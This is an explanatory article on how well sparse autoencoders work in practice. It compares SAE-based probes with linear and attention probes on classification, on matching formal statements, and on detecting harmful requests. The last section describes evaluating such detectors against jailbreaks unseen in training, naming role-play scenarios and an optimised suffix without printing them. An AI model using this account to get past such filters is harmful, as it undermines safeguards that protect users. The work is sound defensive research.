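# How useful are sparse autoencoders in practice?

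## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would make one useful?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the long list of numbers that the larger network computes at some point in its processing and converts it into a short list of active units, chosen from many thousands or even millions. People can label many of these units by what activates them, such as text in Arabic script or legal terms. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by studying its internals, and it has been among that field's most popular tools since 2023. Researchers disagree about whether it also helps with jobs that people outside the field care about, such as catching harmful requests or changing how a model answers.

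### Activations and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an *activation* for each token, which is a vector of numbers. The vector has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small open model used in early SAE work, and several thousand in larger models. Researchers can record all of these numbers and change them while the model runs. If each number had a fixed meaning, such as the fortieth for French and the forty-first for sarcasm, interpreting a model would mostly mean looking up what each number stood for.

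The individual numbers in a model's activations mostly have no single clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron (a single number in certain layers' activations) that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the older image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An observer learns very little from seeing one active, because any of several unrelated things could have activated it.

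The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in full. On this view, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of a dimension of its own. At most n directions in an n-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a layer with a few thousand dimensions has room for a vast number of concepts. The drawback is interference, meaning that when one concept is present, readings along neighbouring directions are also slightly above zero. Interference matters little if each concept is rare, because neighbouring concepts then seldom occur together.

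Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks that had to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

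How far this carries over to real language models is less certain, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network could keep its concepts at right angles and still have polysemantic neurons if those directions are rotated away from the neurons' axes. Bricken and colleagues show that training can also favour polysemantic neurons when there is no superposition. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and each of four contexts calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to both. Finally, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026)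 reviews work suggesting that some concepts have a more complicated shape than a single direction, which matters for SAEs because they assume single directions.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

If the hypothesis is roughly right, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set. We might find that set by searching for directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild every activation. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning, and an SAE solves it approximately with little compute. Many papers call the SAE's units "features", but *latents* is less ambiguous because "feature" can also mean the concept in the model that a unit is supposed to match.

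The encoder turns an activation x into a strength zᵢ for each latent i:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned list of weights, bᵢ a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a latent is either silent or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the active latents' *decoder directions* dᵢ, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

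Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small, in the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give it:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. Without it, the SAE could minimize the loss by setting every latent to zero. The second term, the sparsity penalty, increases with the strength of each latent. Without it, the SAE could copy any activation perfectly by using two latents for each dimension, one for positive values and one for negative, which would explain nothing. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, without changing anything else.

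A small example shows the penalty at work. Take activations with only two numbers, and three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, with the constant c at zero. The activation (1.2, 1.6) has two exact reconstructions. One uses the first latent at strength 1.2 and the second at 1.6. The other uses the third latent alone at strength 2. The error is zero in both cases, but the penalty is λ × 2.8 in the first and λ × 2 in the second, so training favours the single latent. (Strictly, it favours a strength a little under 2. With λ = 0.1 the loss is lowest at 1.95, a known defect of this kind of penalty, which researchers call shrinkage.)

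The encoder is harder to get right. If it only measured the activation's component along each of the three directions, it would return 1.2, 1.6 and 2. All three latents would switch on, and the rebuilt vector would be (2.4, 3.2), twice as long as it should be. The encoder has to learn weights, such as (1, −0.75), that keep the first latent off here but still let it switch on for (1, 0).

In the same example, the model may actually store two separate concepts on the two axes, and both may happen to be present. The SAE will still use the third latent, because activating one latent instead of two gives a smaller sparsity penalty. SAEs assume that models store concepts sparsely, and the loss doesn't test that assumption.

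In practice the numbers are far larger. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token (this average is the SAE's *L0*), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Later designs include TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active, and Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

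### How latents get their labels

Training gives each latent a direction but no label. To label a latent, someone has to look at the texts on which it is most active, or turn it up or down and watch the output. Nobody can do that by hand for millions of latents, so a language model usually writes the labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues gave GPT-4 samples of text on which a latent was active and asked for a short description. A language model then used that description to predict the latent's strength on other text, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual strength. Among the first five latents in one of their SAEs, a label about the number 5 scored 0.57, "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, last names 0.33, and legal terms 0.19. "Actions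 performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than no label at all. On average, the latents scored clearly higher than neurons and other standard decompositions in the early layers, but the lead shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer.

A label can also correctly describe the text on which a latent fires but wrongly suggest that it fires on all such text. Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Yet the latent regularly missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fired instead. These misses matter little to someone who wants to understand the model, but they make the latent less reliable as a detector of Arabic script.

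Labels for latents can instead come from data that people have already labelled. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users tag by subject. They matched each tag with the latents whose activity best predicted it.

### Reading a latent and writing to it

Researchers can use a labeled latent in two ways. They can read its activation as a sign that the concept is present, which makes the latent a classifier, or they can change its activation to alter what the model does next.

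The established alternative to SAEs for reading activations is the *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to learn one weight for each number in the raw activation. An even simpler alternative, the *difference in means*, subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones and measures activations along the resulting direction. An *SAE probe* uses a few chosen latents instead of the raw activation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted a classifier to the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative training examples.

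The SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they hold no information that the activation lacks. Any advantage of training a classifier on the latents must therefore come from the form the information takes. A classifier that chooses among concepts might need fewer examples, or tolerate more mistakes in them, than a linear probe, which chooses among arbitrary directions. A person could also read the latents' labels and remove a latent that is unrelated to the task. Such a latent would reflect a *spurious correlation*, a cue that happens to predict the answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the concept. Spurious correlations cause errors *out of distribution* (OOD), on test data that differ in kind from the training data. For example, one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the OOD version changed the language.

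The usual score for such classifiers is the *AUROC*, which some papers shorten to AUC. It is the chance that the classifier rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, which makes classifiers easy to compare, but a deployed filter still needs a threshold.

Writing to a latent is *steering*, a term that covers any change to a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. In the procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen take over from Templeton and colleagues, one encodes the activation, clamps latent i to a chosen value α, decodes, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Almost everything in this sequence cancels, and what remains is

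x′ = x + (α − zᵢ) dᵢ

Steering with an SAE means adding a multiple of one vector to the activation. Any other vector, such as a difference in means, can be added in the same way and the results compared. *Ablation* is the special case α = 0, which removes the latent's contribution. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that fired on apostrophes, the main effect was to make the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token, as expected if the model uses that direction to write "let's" and possessives. SAE training doesn't use the model's output, so a result like this is evidence that a label fits. Templeton and colleagues found more dramatic cases, including a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that led the model to describe itself as the bridge when set to ten times its normal maximum. None of these results shows that steering with an SAE works better than prompting the model.

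### Why reconstruction cannot settle the matter

Researchers can judge most machine learning methods by a test score. For SAEs, the natural candidate is the loss or one of its parts, such as how well the SAE rebuilds activations at a given L0. Early work relied on such figures because there was nothing better. But researchers want to know whether the latents match the concepts that the model uses, and checking this would require a list of those concepts, which exists only for toy networks whose builders put the concepts in. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory single measure of quality and relied partly on inspecting latents by eye. Templeton and colleagues showed that their loss fell smoothly with more computing power, but added that "it's unclear that they're really getting at the fundamental thing we care about".

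Partial checks of SAEs are not reassuring. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, so it had the concepts, but the SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. SAEs can also score well without learning much. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

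Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that SAEs should be tested on a *downstream task*, meaning one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, so that other methods can compete on it. Telling harmful requests from harmless ones is such a task, but finding interpretable latents is not. The comparison also needs a *baseline*, the simpler or standard method that people would use if SAEs did not exist. The result would show whether an SAE is worth using for the task, though it would not prove whether the latents are the model's true concepts.

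Calls for tests of this sort came soon after the method's first successes. SAEs themselves are older. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for SAEs as tools of discovery, recounts that researchers trained them on images in the early 2010s and found latents for edges. SAEs became popular for language models after Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues published papers within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer, and whether the method would scale was an open question until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published their results on Claude 3 Sonnet. In June, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. In August, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs that covers every layer of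 two of its Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training had kept such research largely inside industry, and most independent tests since then have used their SAEs. The researcher Stephen Casper had objected on the day the Claude paper came out, in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024), that it offered cherry-picked demonstrations and no evidence that SAEs beat existing methods at any practical task. This was slightly unfair to Templeton and colleagues, who had compared some of their latents with directions computed from the same handful of examples and found that the latents usually steered better. But they too wrote that it remained to be seen whether this was a compelling advantage in practice. In 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test, comparing SAEs with five kinds of baseline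 on 113 classification datasets.

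## Do classifiers built on sparse autoencoders beat simpler classifiers?

Classifiers built on sparse autoencoders did not beat simpler ones on average, even in the conditions where Kantamneni and colleagues had most expected them to. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B, the Google model used in most of the experiments, has 3,584 weights, so with few or mislabelled examples it can easily learn chance patterns in the sample. A probe limited to a few relevant latents should be less prone to this.

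### From latents to a classifier

Each of the 113 datasets contains texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens, labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question. Some questions are easy to answer from the text, such as whether a sentence contains "living room" or whether a program is in Python. Others would be hard for a human reader, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each text, Kantamneni and colleagues recorded the activation on the last token, because by that point the model has processed the rest of the text. They used layer 20, where the baselines did best.

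They trained five kinds of baseline on these activations. Logistic regression is the usual form of linear probe. PCA regression compresses the activation to its main directions of variation, then applies logistic regression. The nearest-neighbours method classifies an example using the labels of the most similar training examples. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, and the last baseline was a small neural network. They chose from ten settings for each method. Logistic regression, one of the simplest of the five, was most often the best.

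The SAE probe needs one more step, because the SAEs had up to a million latents and the training sets at most 1,024 examples. For each latent i, Kantamneni and colleagues computed

Δᵢ = | average of zᵢ on positive examples − average of zᵢ on negative examples |

and kept the k latents with the largest differences. A latent that averages 3.0 on positive examples and 0.2 on negative ones has a difference of 2.8 and stays in. One that averages 5.0 and 4.9 is more active on the positives than the first, but it is almost as active on the negatives, so its difference is only 0.1 and it drops out. The rule is crude, since it ignores how much a latent varies within each class. A weak latent that averages 0.4 and 0 would rank below one that averages 5.0 and 4.0, even if the weak one separated the classes perfectly.

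They then fitted a logistic regression to the chosen latents, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. They set k to 16 to keep the probe readable by a person, or to 128 for better scores. The number of latents in the SAE's dictionary hardly mattered. A higher L0 and a larger k both made better probes, but they also make it harder for a person to see what a probe relies on. For the main tests, they used the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three dictionary sizes (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents).

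### The quiver of arrows

With 113 datasets and several SAE probes for each, some probes will beat the baselines by luck. A researcher who reports the probe with the best test score will therefore see an advantage even if SAE probes are no better. A practitioner can't choose a probe this way, because the test set represents data that nobody has labelled yet.

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared two imaginary practitioners, one who could use only the five baselines and one who could also use SAE probes. Each chose the method that scored best on validation data, a labelled portion held back from training, and only then evaluated it on the test set. They measured the value of SAE probes as the second practitioner's test AUROC minus the first's.

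As a hypothetical example, suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 in validation and 0.90 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The practitioner who can also choose SAE probes picks the SAE probe and gets a test score 0.02 lower than the practitioner who can't. If the SAE probe scores 0.89 in validation instead, both practitioners pick logistic regression and get the same test score, even if the SAE probe would have done better on the test. An SAE probe helps only if it scores higher than the other methods both in validation and on the test.

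In standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, validation selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that this design may put SAEs at a slight disadvantage, because adding several probes makes it more likely that one does well in validation by luck. However, when they compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline without the selection step, the SAE probes still did worse.

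### Scarce data, lopsided classes and wrong labels

Kantamneni and colleagues had not expected SAE probes to win with ample clean data, so the results under harder conditions matter more. For data scarcity, they trained on 20 sample sizes, from 2 examples to 1,024. For class imbalance, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. For label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random and tested on correct ones. With half the labels flipped, a balanced training set carries no information about the right answer. Noisy labels also corrupt the validation data, so in that case they dropped the quiver and compared logistic regression on activations with a single SAE probe of 128 latents.

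On average across the datasets, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any sample size, class balance or noise level. Yet in each regime, validation chose SAE probes on as many as 40 datasets in some settings. With very few examples, most methods scored perfectly in validation, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke such ties in favour of the SAE. SAE probes were therefore usually chosen when examples were scarce, which is where they had the strongest theoretical case, but the average test score still didn't rise.

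The results were similar on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs from a different public collection. Unlike with Gemma, SAE probes did noticeably better on a few datasets, but they again gave no average gain in standard conditions or in these three regimes.

The paper's two first authors, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, had been more favourable in an earlier post, which recommended SAE probes as a useful addition to a practitioner's methods, especially for small or mislabelled training sets. They explain why they changed their minds in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They had been excited by wins on some very noisy datasets, but had found those wins by taking the highest score on the test data. When they chose by validation score instead, they couldn't reliably tell whether the SAE probe or the baseline would do better on a given dataset, and they concluded that the earlier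 wins were probably chance. Stronger baselines removed other apparent advantages. For instance, they had thought that only SAE latents could expose certain faults in datasets, but logistic regression exposed the same faults. They write that this was discouraging because they had wanted SAEs to win, so lack of effort on the SAE side is a less likely explanation for the negative result.

Smaller comparisons gave similar results. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues mainly for comparing steering methods, difference in means also beat SAEs at detecting concepts. In *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, an informal test on two small Pythia models, logistic regression classified reviews as positive or negative less accurately from SAE latents than from the original activations. The test used all the latents instead of a selected few, so the choice of latents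 can't explain the lower accuracy. But it covered only one concept, and its author did not rule out a bug.

### Test data that differ from the training data

For eight of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also built or borrowed shifted (out-of-distribution) test sets. Two were deliberately harder versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment. For three phrase-detection tasks, they changed the language of the text. For the last three, about historical figures, they changed how the names were written or substituted cartoon characters. The one SAE probe they tested on these sets often generalized worse than logistic regression.

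The "living room" task shows why. One latent had a near-perfect AUROC of 0.99 on the English test sentences but only 0.64 on the French versions, even though its label, about mentions of living rooms, matched the task exactly. When Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages, they found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The label was accurate for English text but didn't indicate that the latent was confined to it. A probe that relies mainly on this latent also does worse on French, whereas a linear probe can use any direction in the activation, including one that the model shares between languages.

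They also tested whether spurious correlations caused the poor generalization. For three of the tasks on which SAE probes had generalized badly, they took the eight latents with the largest differences and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label them. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the latents by how relevant their labels were to the task. Using only the most relevant latent instead of all eight raised the shifted AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, and did not help on the third. These gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift, so most of the drop came from relevant latents that stopped working. The labels also did not reliably predict which latents would work. Of the eight "living room" latents, o1 ranked one about laboratory equipment last, but it had the highest AUROC on the French text, at 0.648.

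Three of the eight tasks are language tasks, and SAEs trained on text in many languages might do better on them. But practitioners usually don't know in advance how new data will differ, and reading a latent's label was supposed to guard against unexpected differences.

### Reading the whole prompt

By contrast, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024) that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines on a synthetic dataset about bioweapons. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary experiments that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

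Their probes used every token of the prompt, taking the highest value each latent reached on any token (max-pooling). This suits latents well, because a latent's maximum indicates whether its concept came up at all. They also max-pooled each number in the raw activations for the baseline. The method suits the baseline less well, because a single number in an activation usually mixes many concepts, so its maximum over a long text means very little.

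Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on a random sample of their datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token beat last-token baselines on 2.2% of them. With max-pooling, the SAE probes' share of wins rose to 19.6%. Then they built a baseline that could also use the whole prompt. This attention probe learns two vectors, q and v, and scores a text with activations x₁, x₂, … as

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = softmax(xₜ · q)

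The softmax turns the products xₜ · q into positive weights that add up to one. The vector q therefore determines how much each token counts, and v acts as an ordinary linear probe on the weighted tokens. In a long message with one abusive sentence, the probe can learn to put most of the weight on that sentence. When this probe was added to the baselines, and validation data was used to choose between last-token and whole-prompt versions of both the SAE probes and the baselines, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

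The three percentages match small counts of 1, 9 and 4 wins out of the 46 datasets listed in the full results, although the text gives the sample as 60. On one hate-speech dataset, logistic regression on the last token scored 0.722, the best SAE probe over all tokens 0.788, and the attention probe 0.812. Most of the SAE's apparent advantage there came from using more of the text. On a dataset about diseases of the digestive system, the SAE probe kept its lead, with 0.686 against 0.655. Five changed results are too few to estimate precisely how often SAE probes win, but they do show how much the answer depends on the effort put into the baseline.

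The same objection applies to a finding by Gallifant and colleagues (2025) that classifiers using pooled latents beat baseline probes on safety-related texts. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that those baselines used only a single token. Gallifant and colleagues also reported that reducing each latent to on or off helps, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that this made their own pooled probes worse.

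### Would a perfect SAE pass this test?

A commenter on the *Takeaways* post imagined a perfect SAE, in which every latent matched one of the model's concepts and the reconstruction was exact. Such an SAE would be extremely valuable for understanding how the model works, but a probe built on it might still lose to a baseline. The model may not represent the concept a task needs at layer 20, and it may not represent some concepts as single directions at any layer. A baseline can still combine many weakly related signals, which a probe limited to 16 or 128 latents cannot do. Some tasks may also depend on more concepts than the probe has latents.

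The complaint about the layer is fair, particularly because the researchers used the baselines' scores to choose the layer for every method. A fairer comparison would include each method at several layers. Another participant in the discussion agreed that the choice somewhat favours ordinary probes, but would be surprised if it made a big difference. Nobody in the exchange had run the experiment. Kantamneni and colleagues concede in the paper that even the model's true concepts might give a classifier only a mild advantage.

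These objections limit what we can conclude from the result about SAEs as descriptions of a model. They matter little to someone who has labelled examples and wants a classifier, because that person has to use existing SAEs. For classification, the evidence favours logistic regression on the activations, or an attention probe where the relevant passage could be anywhere in the text. Newer SAE designs did not make significantly better probes.

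### Matching statements without labels

The most favourable evidence so far comes from a task with nothing to train a probe on. Mathematicians who want a computer to check their proofs write them in a formal language, such as Lean 4, Isabelle, Metamath or HOL Light, and the same problem looks very different in each. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) take a statement in Lean 4 and try to find the same problem among all the statements in another language.

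Their method, SAE-IDF, has no training stage of its own. It runs each statement through Gemma-2-9B, encodes the activation on every token with an SAE from Gemma Scope, and represents the statement by the average of these codes. Comparing the averages by cosine, the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way, works badly because some latents are active on almost every token, which makes all formal statements look alike. One such latent, labelled as responding to mathematical or programming notation, is active on 99% of the tokens in a large general collection of text.

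The remedy comes from text search, where rare words count for more than common ones. Yang and colleagues multiply each latent's value by its inverse document frequency,

idf = log( N / (1 + n) ), or zero if this is negative

where N is the number of statements in the collection and n the number on which the latent fires. In a collection of 500, a latent that fires on all of them gets weight zero, one that fires on 250 gets 0.69, and one that fires on 5 gets 4.42.

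As a toy example, suppose there are three latents, for notation, rounding and trigonometry. The query has the values (10, 1, 0), the right answer (3, 1, 0) and a wrong answer (10, 0, 1). Without weights, the cosine with the query is 0.975 for the right answer and 0.990 for the wrong one, because the notation latent dominates. If that latent fires on every statement, its weight is zero, and the cosines become 1 and 0. Something similar happened with a real problem about rounding numbers down. Its HOL Light version ranked 7th by raw activations, 131st by unweighted SAE codes and first by weighted ones, with a latent for "floor and rounding operations" contributing most.

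The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. For each query, a method gets 1 if the right statement comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/10 if tenth, and so on. Its score is the average over all queries. Each query is a Lean 4 statement, and the columns give the language of the candidates.

| Method | Isabelle | Metamath | HOL Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of words or characters | 0.825 | 0.615 | 0.741 |
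| Raw activations | 0.912 | 0.210 | 0.539 |
| SAE codes, unweighted | 0.882 | 0.095 | 0.493 |
| Random dictionary, weighted by rarity | 0.865 | 0.146 | 0.349 |
| SAE codes, weighted by rarity | 0.961 | 0.661 | 0.898 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a trained search model | 0.992 | 0.972 | 0.975 |

Weighted SAE codes beat the raw activations by a wide margin wherever the notation differs a lot from Lean's. Both the weights and the learned dictionary seem to matter. Without the weights, the codes did worse than raw activations in all three languages. A random dictionary with the same number of units, about the same sparsity and the same weighting method did even worse in two of them. Yang and colleagues also tried to improve the raw activations, for example by rescaling them so that no direction dominates. Their best method scored 0.465 on Metamath and 0.786 on HOL Light, well below the SAE codes. The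 weighted codes beat raw activations on these two languages in all 39 configurations they tried, across different layers, dictionary sizes and models.

This is consistent with the probing results, because probes have labels and matching doesn't. A linear probe can learn from labelled examples which directions matter and ignore the ones that every text shares. Matching needs another way to decide which parts of the activation to trust, and rarity is a usable substitute. Rarity is measured by counting how often a unit comes on, which requires units that are usually off, as latents are and the individual numbers in an activation are not. When labels are available, a latent that rarity weighting discards can even be useful. Kantamneni and colleagues used the same SAE in some of their experiments, and the discarded notation latent was their best single latent on four datasets, with an AUROC of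 at least 0.988, apparently because it tracked the length of the text.

The result is weaker evidence for the practical value of SAEs than the comparison with raw activations suggests, because raw activations are a very poor baseline on Metamath. Plain word overlap, which needs no language model, scores 0.615 there, and the SAE codes improve on that by less than 0.05. The method also depends on having the collection available to compute the weights. When Yang and colleagues measured each latent's rarity in general text instead of in the statements, the Metamath score fell to 0.190, below that of raw activations.

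The trained search model is close to perfect in all three languages. Yang and colleagues suspect that it may have memorized matching statements, which have been public for years, though they admit that Gemma may have been trained on them too. They also argue that a search model needs matched pairs from the field where it will be used, and that these don't exist for a new pair of systems. But they used Qwen3-Embedding-8B without further training, and anyone with statements to match could do the same.

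SAE codes did better on some of the other material. Yang and colleagues ran 12 matching tasks in all, covering program code, database tables and technical vocabularies as well as mathematics. On code, word overlap and SAE codes scored almost the same (0.468 and 0.464). The strongest evidence for SAEs comes from a task that pairs terms from two medical vocabularies, where the weighted codes scored 0.817, against 0.779 for text overlap and 0.739 for the trained search model. Yang and colleagues did not test specialised programs for matching such vocabularies, because each works for only one kind of system, so a hospital that already uses one can't tell from these figures whether to switch.

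## Do they detect harmful requests of a kind not seen in training?

A filter for harmful requests has to catch attacks its developers did not foresee, because users keep inventing new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly under unfamiliar jailbreaks, and that SAE probes did worse. The team had expected SAE probes to cope better than linear probes with such changes, even if they did no better on familiar data. Partly because of this result, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

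### Training on some attacks and testing on others

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would have one latent or a small group of latents for each. A probe restricted to those latents should then ignore patterns that disappear when attackers change their methods, whereas a linear probe might learn them.

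The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. To make the two classes harder to tell apart, the team added jailbreaks to harmful prompts, using three role-play scenarios and a suffix found by an algorithm. They also placed harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused.

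For the out-of-distribution set, they took prompts from other sources, including OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound toxic and that models often refuse by mistake. They added two jailbreaks not used in training and two new harmless tasks, repeating the text in capitals and listing synonyms for its key words. When jailbreaks varied in strength, they trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014, and the out-of-distribution set had 3,850.

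All the probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the model in Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on new prompts of the same kind and about 0.999 on prompts of an unfamiliar kind. The best single latent from Gemma Scope was much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes with five or more latents came close to the linear probe, and those with about 20 fitted the training data and scored almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. On the unfamiliar prompts, however, they were distinctly worse than the linear probe. Choosing the latents by difference in means gave similar results to choosing them by a regression that drives most weights to zero.

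### SAEs trained on conversations

The SAEs may have done poorly because of their training data. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on its activations on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations with the model. They might therefore lack latents that matter mainly in chat, perhaps including some for harmful requests.

Smith and colleagues tested this by training new SAEs on chat data from scratch and by fine-tuning the existing ones on it. Both methods helped about equally. The best single latent improved a lot and in some cases came close to the linear probe, but overall fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap. They also tried resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones left no room for new concepts, and, separately, adding the probes' training prompts to the SAE's training data. Neither change made a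 significant difference, although the second should have helped the SAE learn what the task needed.

They also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe could use all the latents, so any drop in its score cannot be due to a limit on their number. The table shows how much lower it scored than a probe on the original activations.

| SAE | Training data | Test data of the same kind | Out of distribution |
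|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUROC, like the team's main scores, the probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in twenty under the new attacks, compared with about one in a thousand for the probe on the raw activation. The team infers that the SAE discards relevant information. But the information may survive in the reconstruction, and a probe trained on the old attacks may give it the wrong weight. Training a probe on reconstructions of the new attacks would help settle this, because that probe would fail only if the information were gone.

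### Four explanations

Smith and colleagues list four possible explanations and suspect that several apply at once. One is that harmful intent isn't a simple function of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't give a good probe that uses only a few latents. The team sees this as a possible fundamental problem, since harmful intent is the sort of concept that people want a tool to isolate. Another explanation is that the concept is vague and depends on the values of whoever labelled the data. It would then be surprising that a linear probe found a single direction that separated the classes across several datasets.

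The next two explanations concern flaws in current SAEs. The model may represent the right concepts while the latents capture them badly, as with the "living room" latent that didn't fire on French text. Or the dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents. Better SAEs might fix both problems. The gains from chat fine-tuning support this view, though much of the gap remained after every variation the team tried.

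The last explanation is that SAEs also have latents for spurious cues. An SAE learns whatever patterns help it reconstruct activations, whether or not they will still matter under a new attack. A probe with 20 latents can therefore include irrelevant ones. The team had already removed some spurious cues from the data, after using latents to find formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca. This cleaning helped the linear probe as well, so SAEs may have contributed to its score of 0.999.

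### What the gap says about SAEs

In the comments, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected, like the commenter on the *Takeaways* post, that even a perfect SAE might not do best in a test of this kind. He thought the team had tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. He considered the conceptual case for this already weak, and thought the negative result was evidence against interpretability in general more than against SAEs. He would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use.

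Another reader in the same discussion as Marks pointed out that the model's notion of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's. A latent that matched the model's notion exactly would then score worse than a probe fitted to the benchmark's labels, even though it might better predict what the model will do. The reader suggested having the probes predict something about the model instead, such as whether it will refuse.

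One of the DeepMind researchers replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with an SAE probe slightly worse than the linear probe, but he thought the gap was large enough to suggest that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

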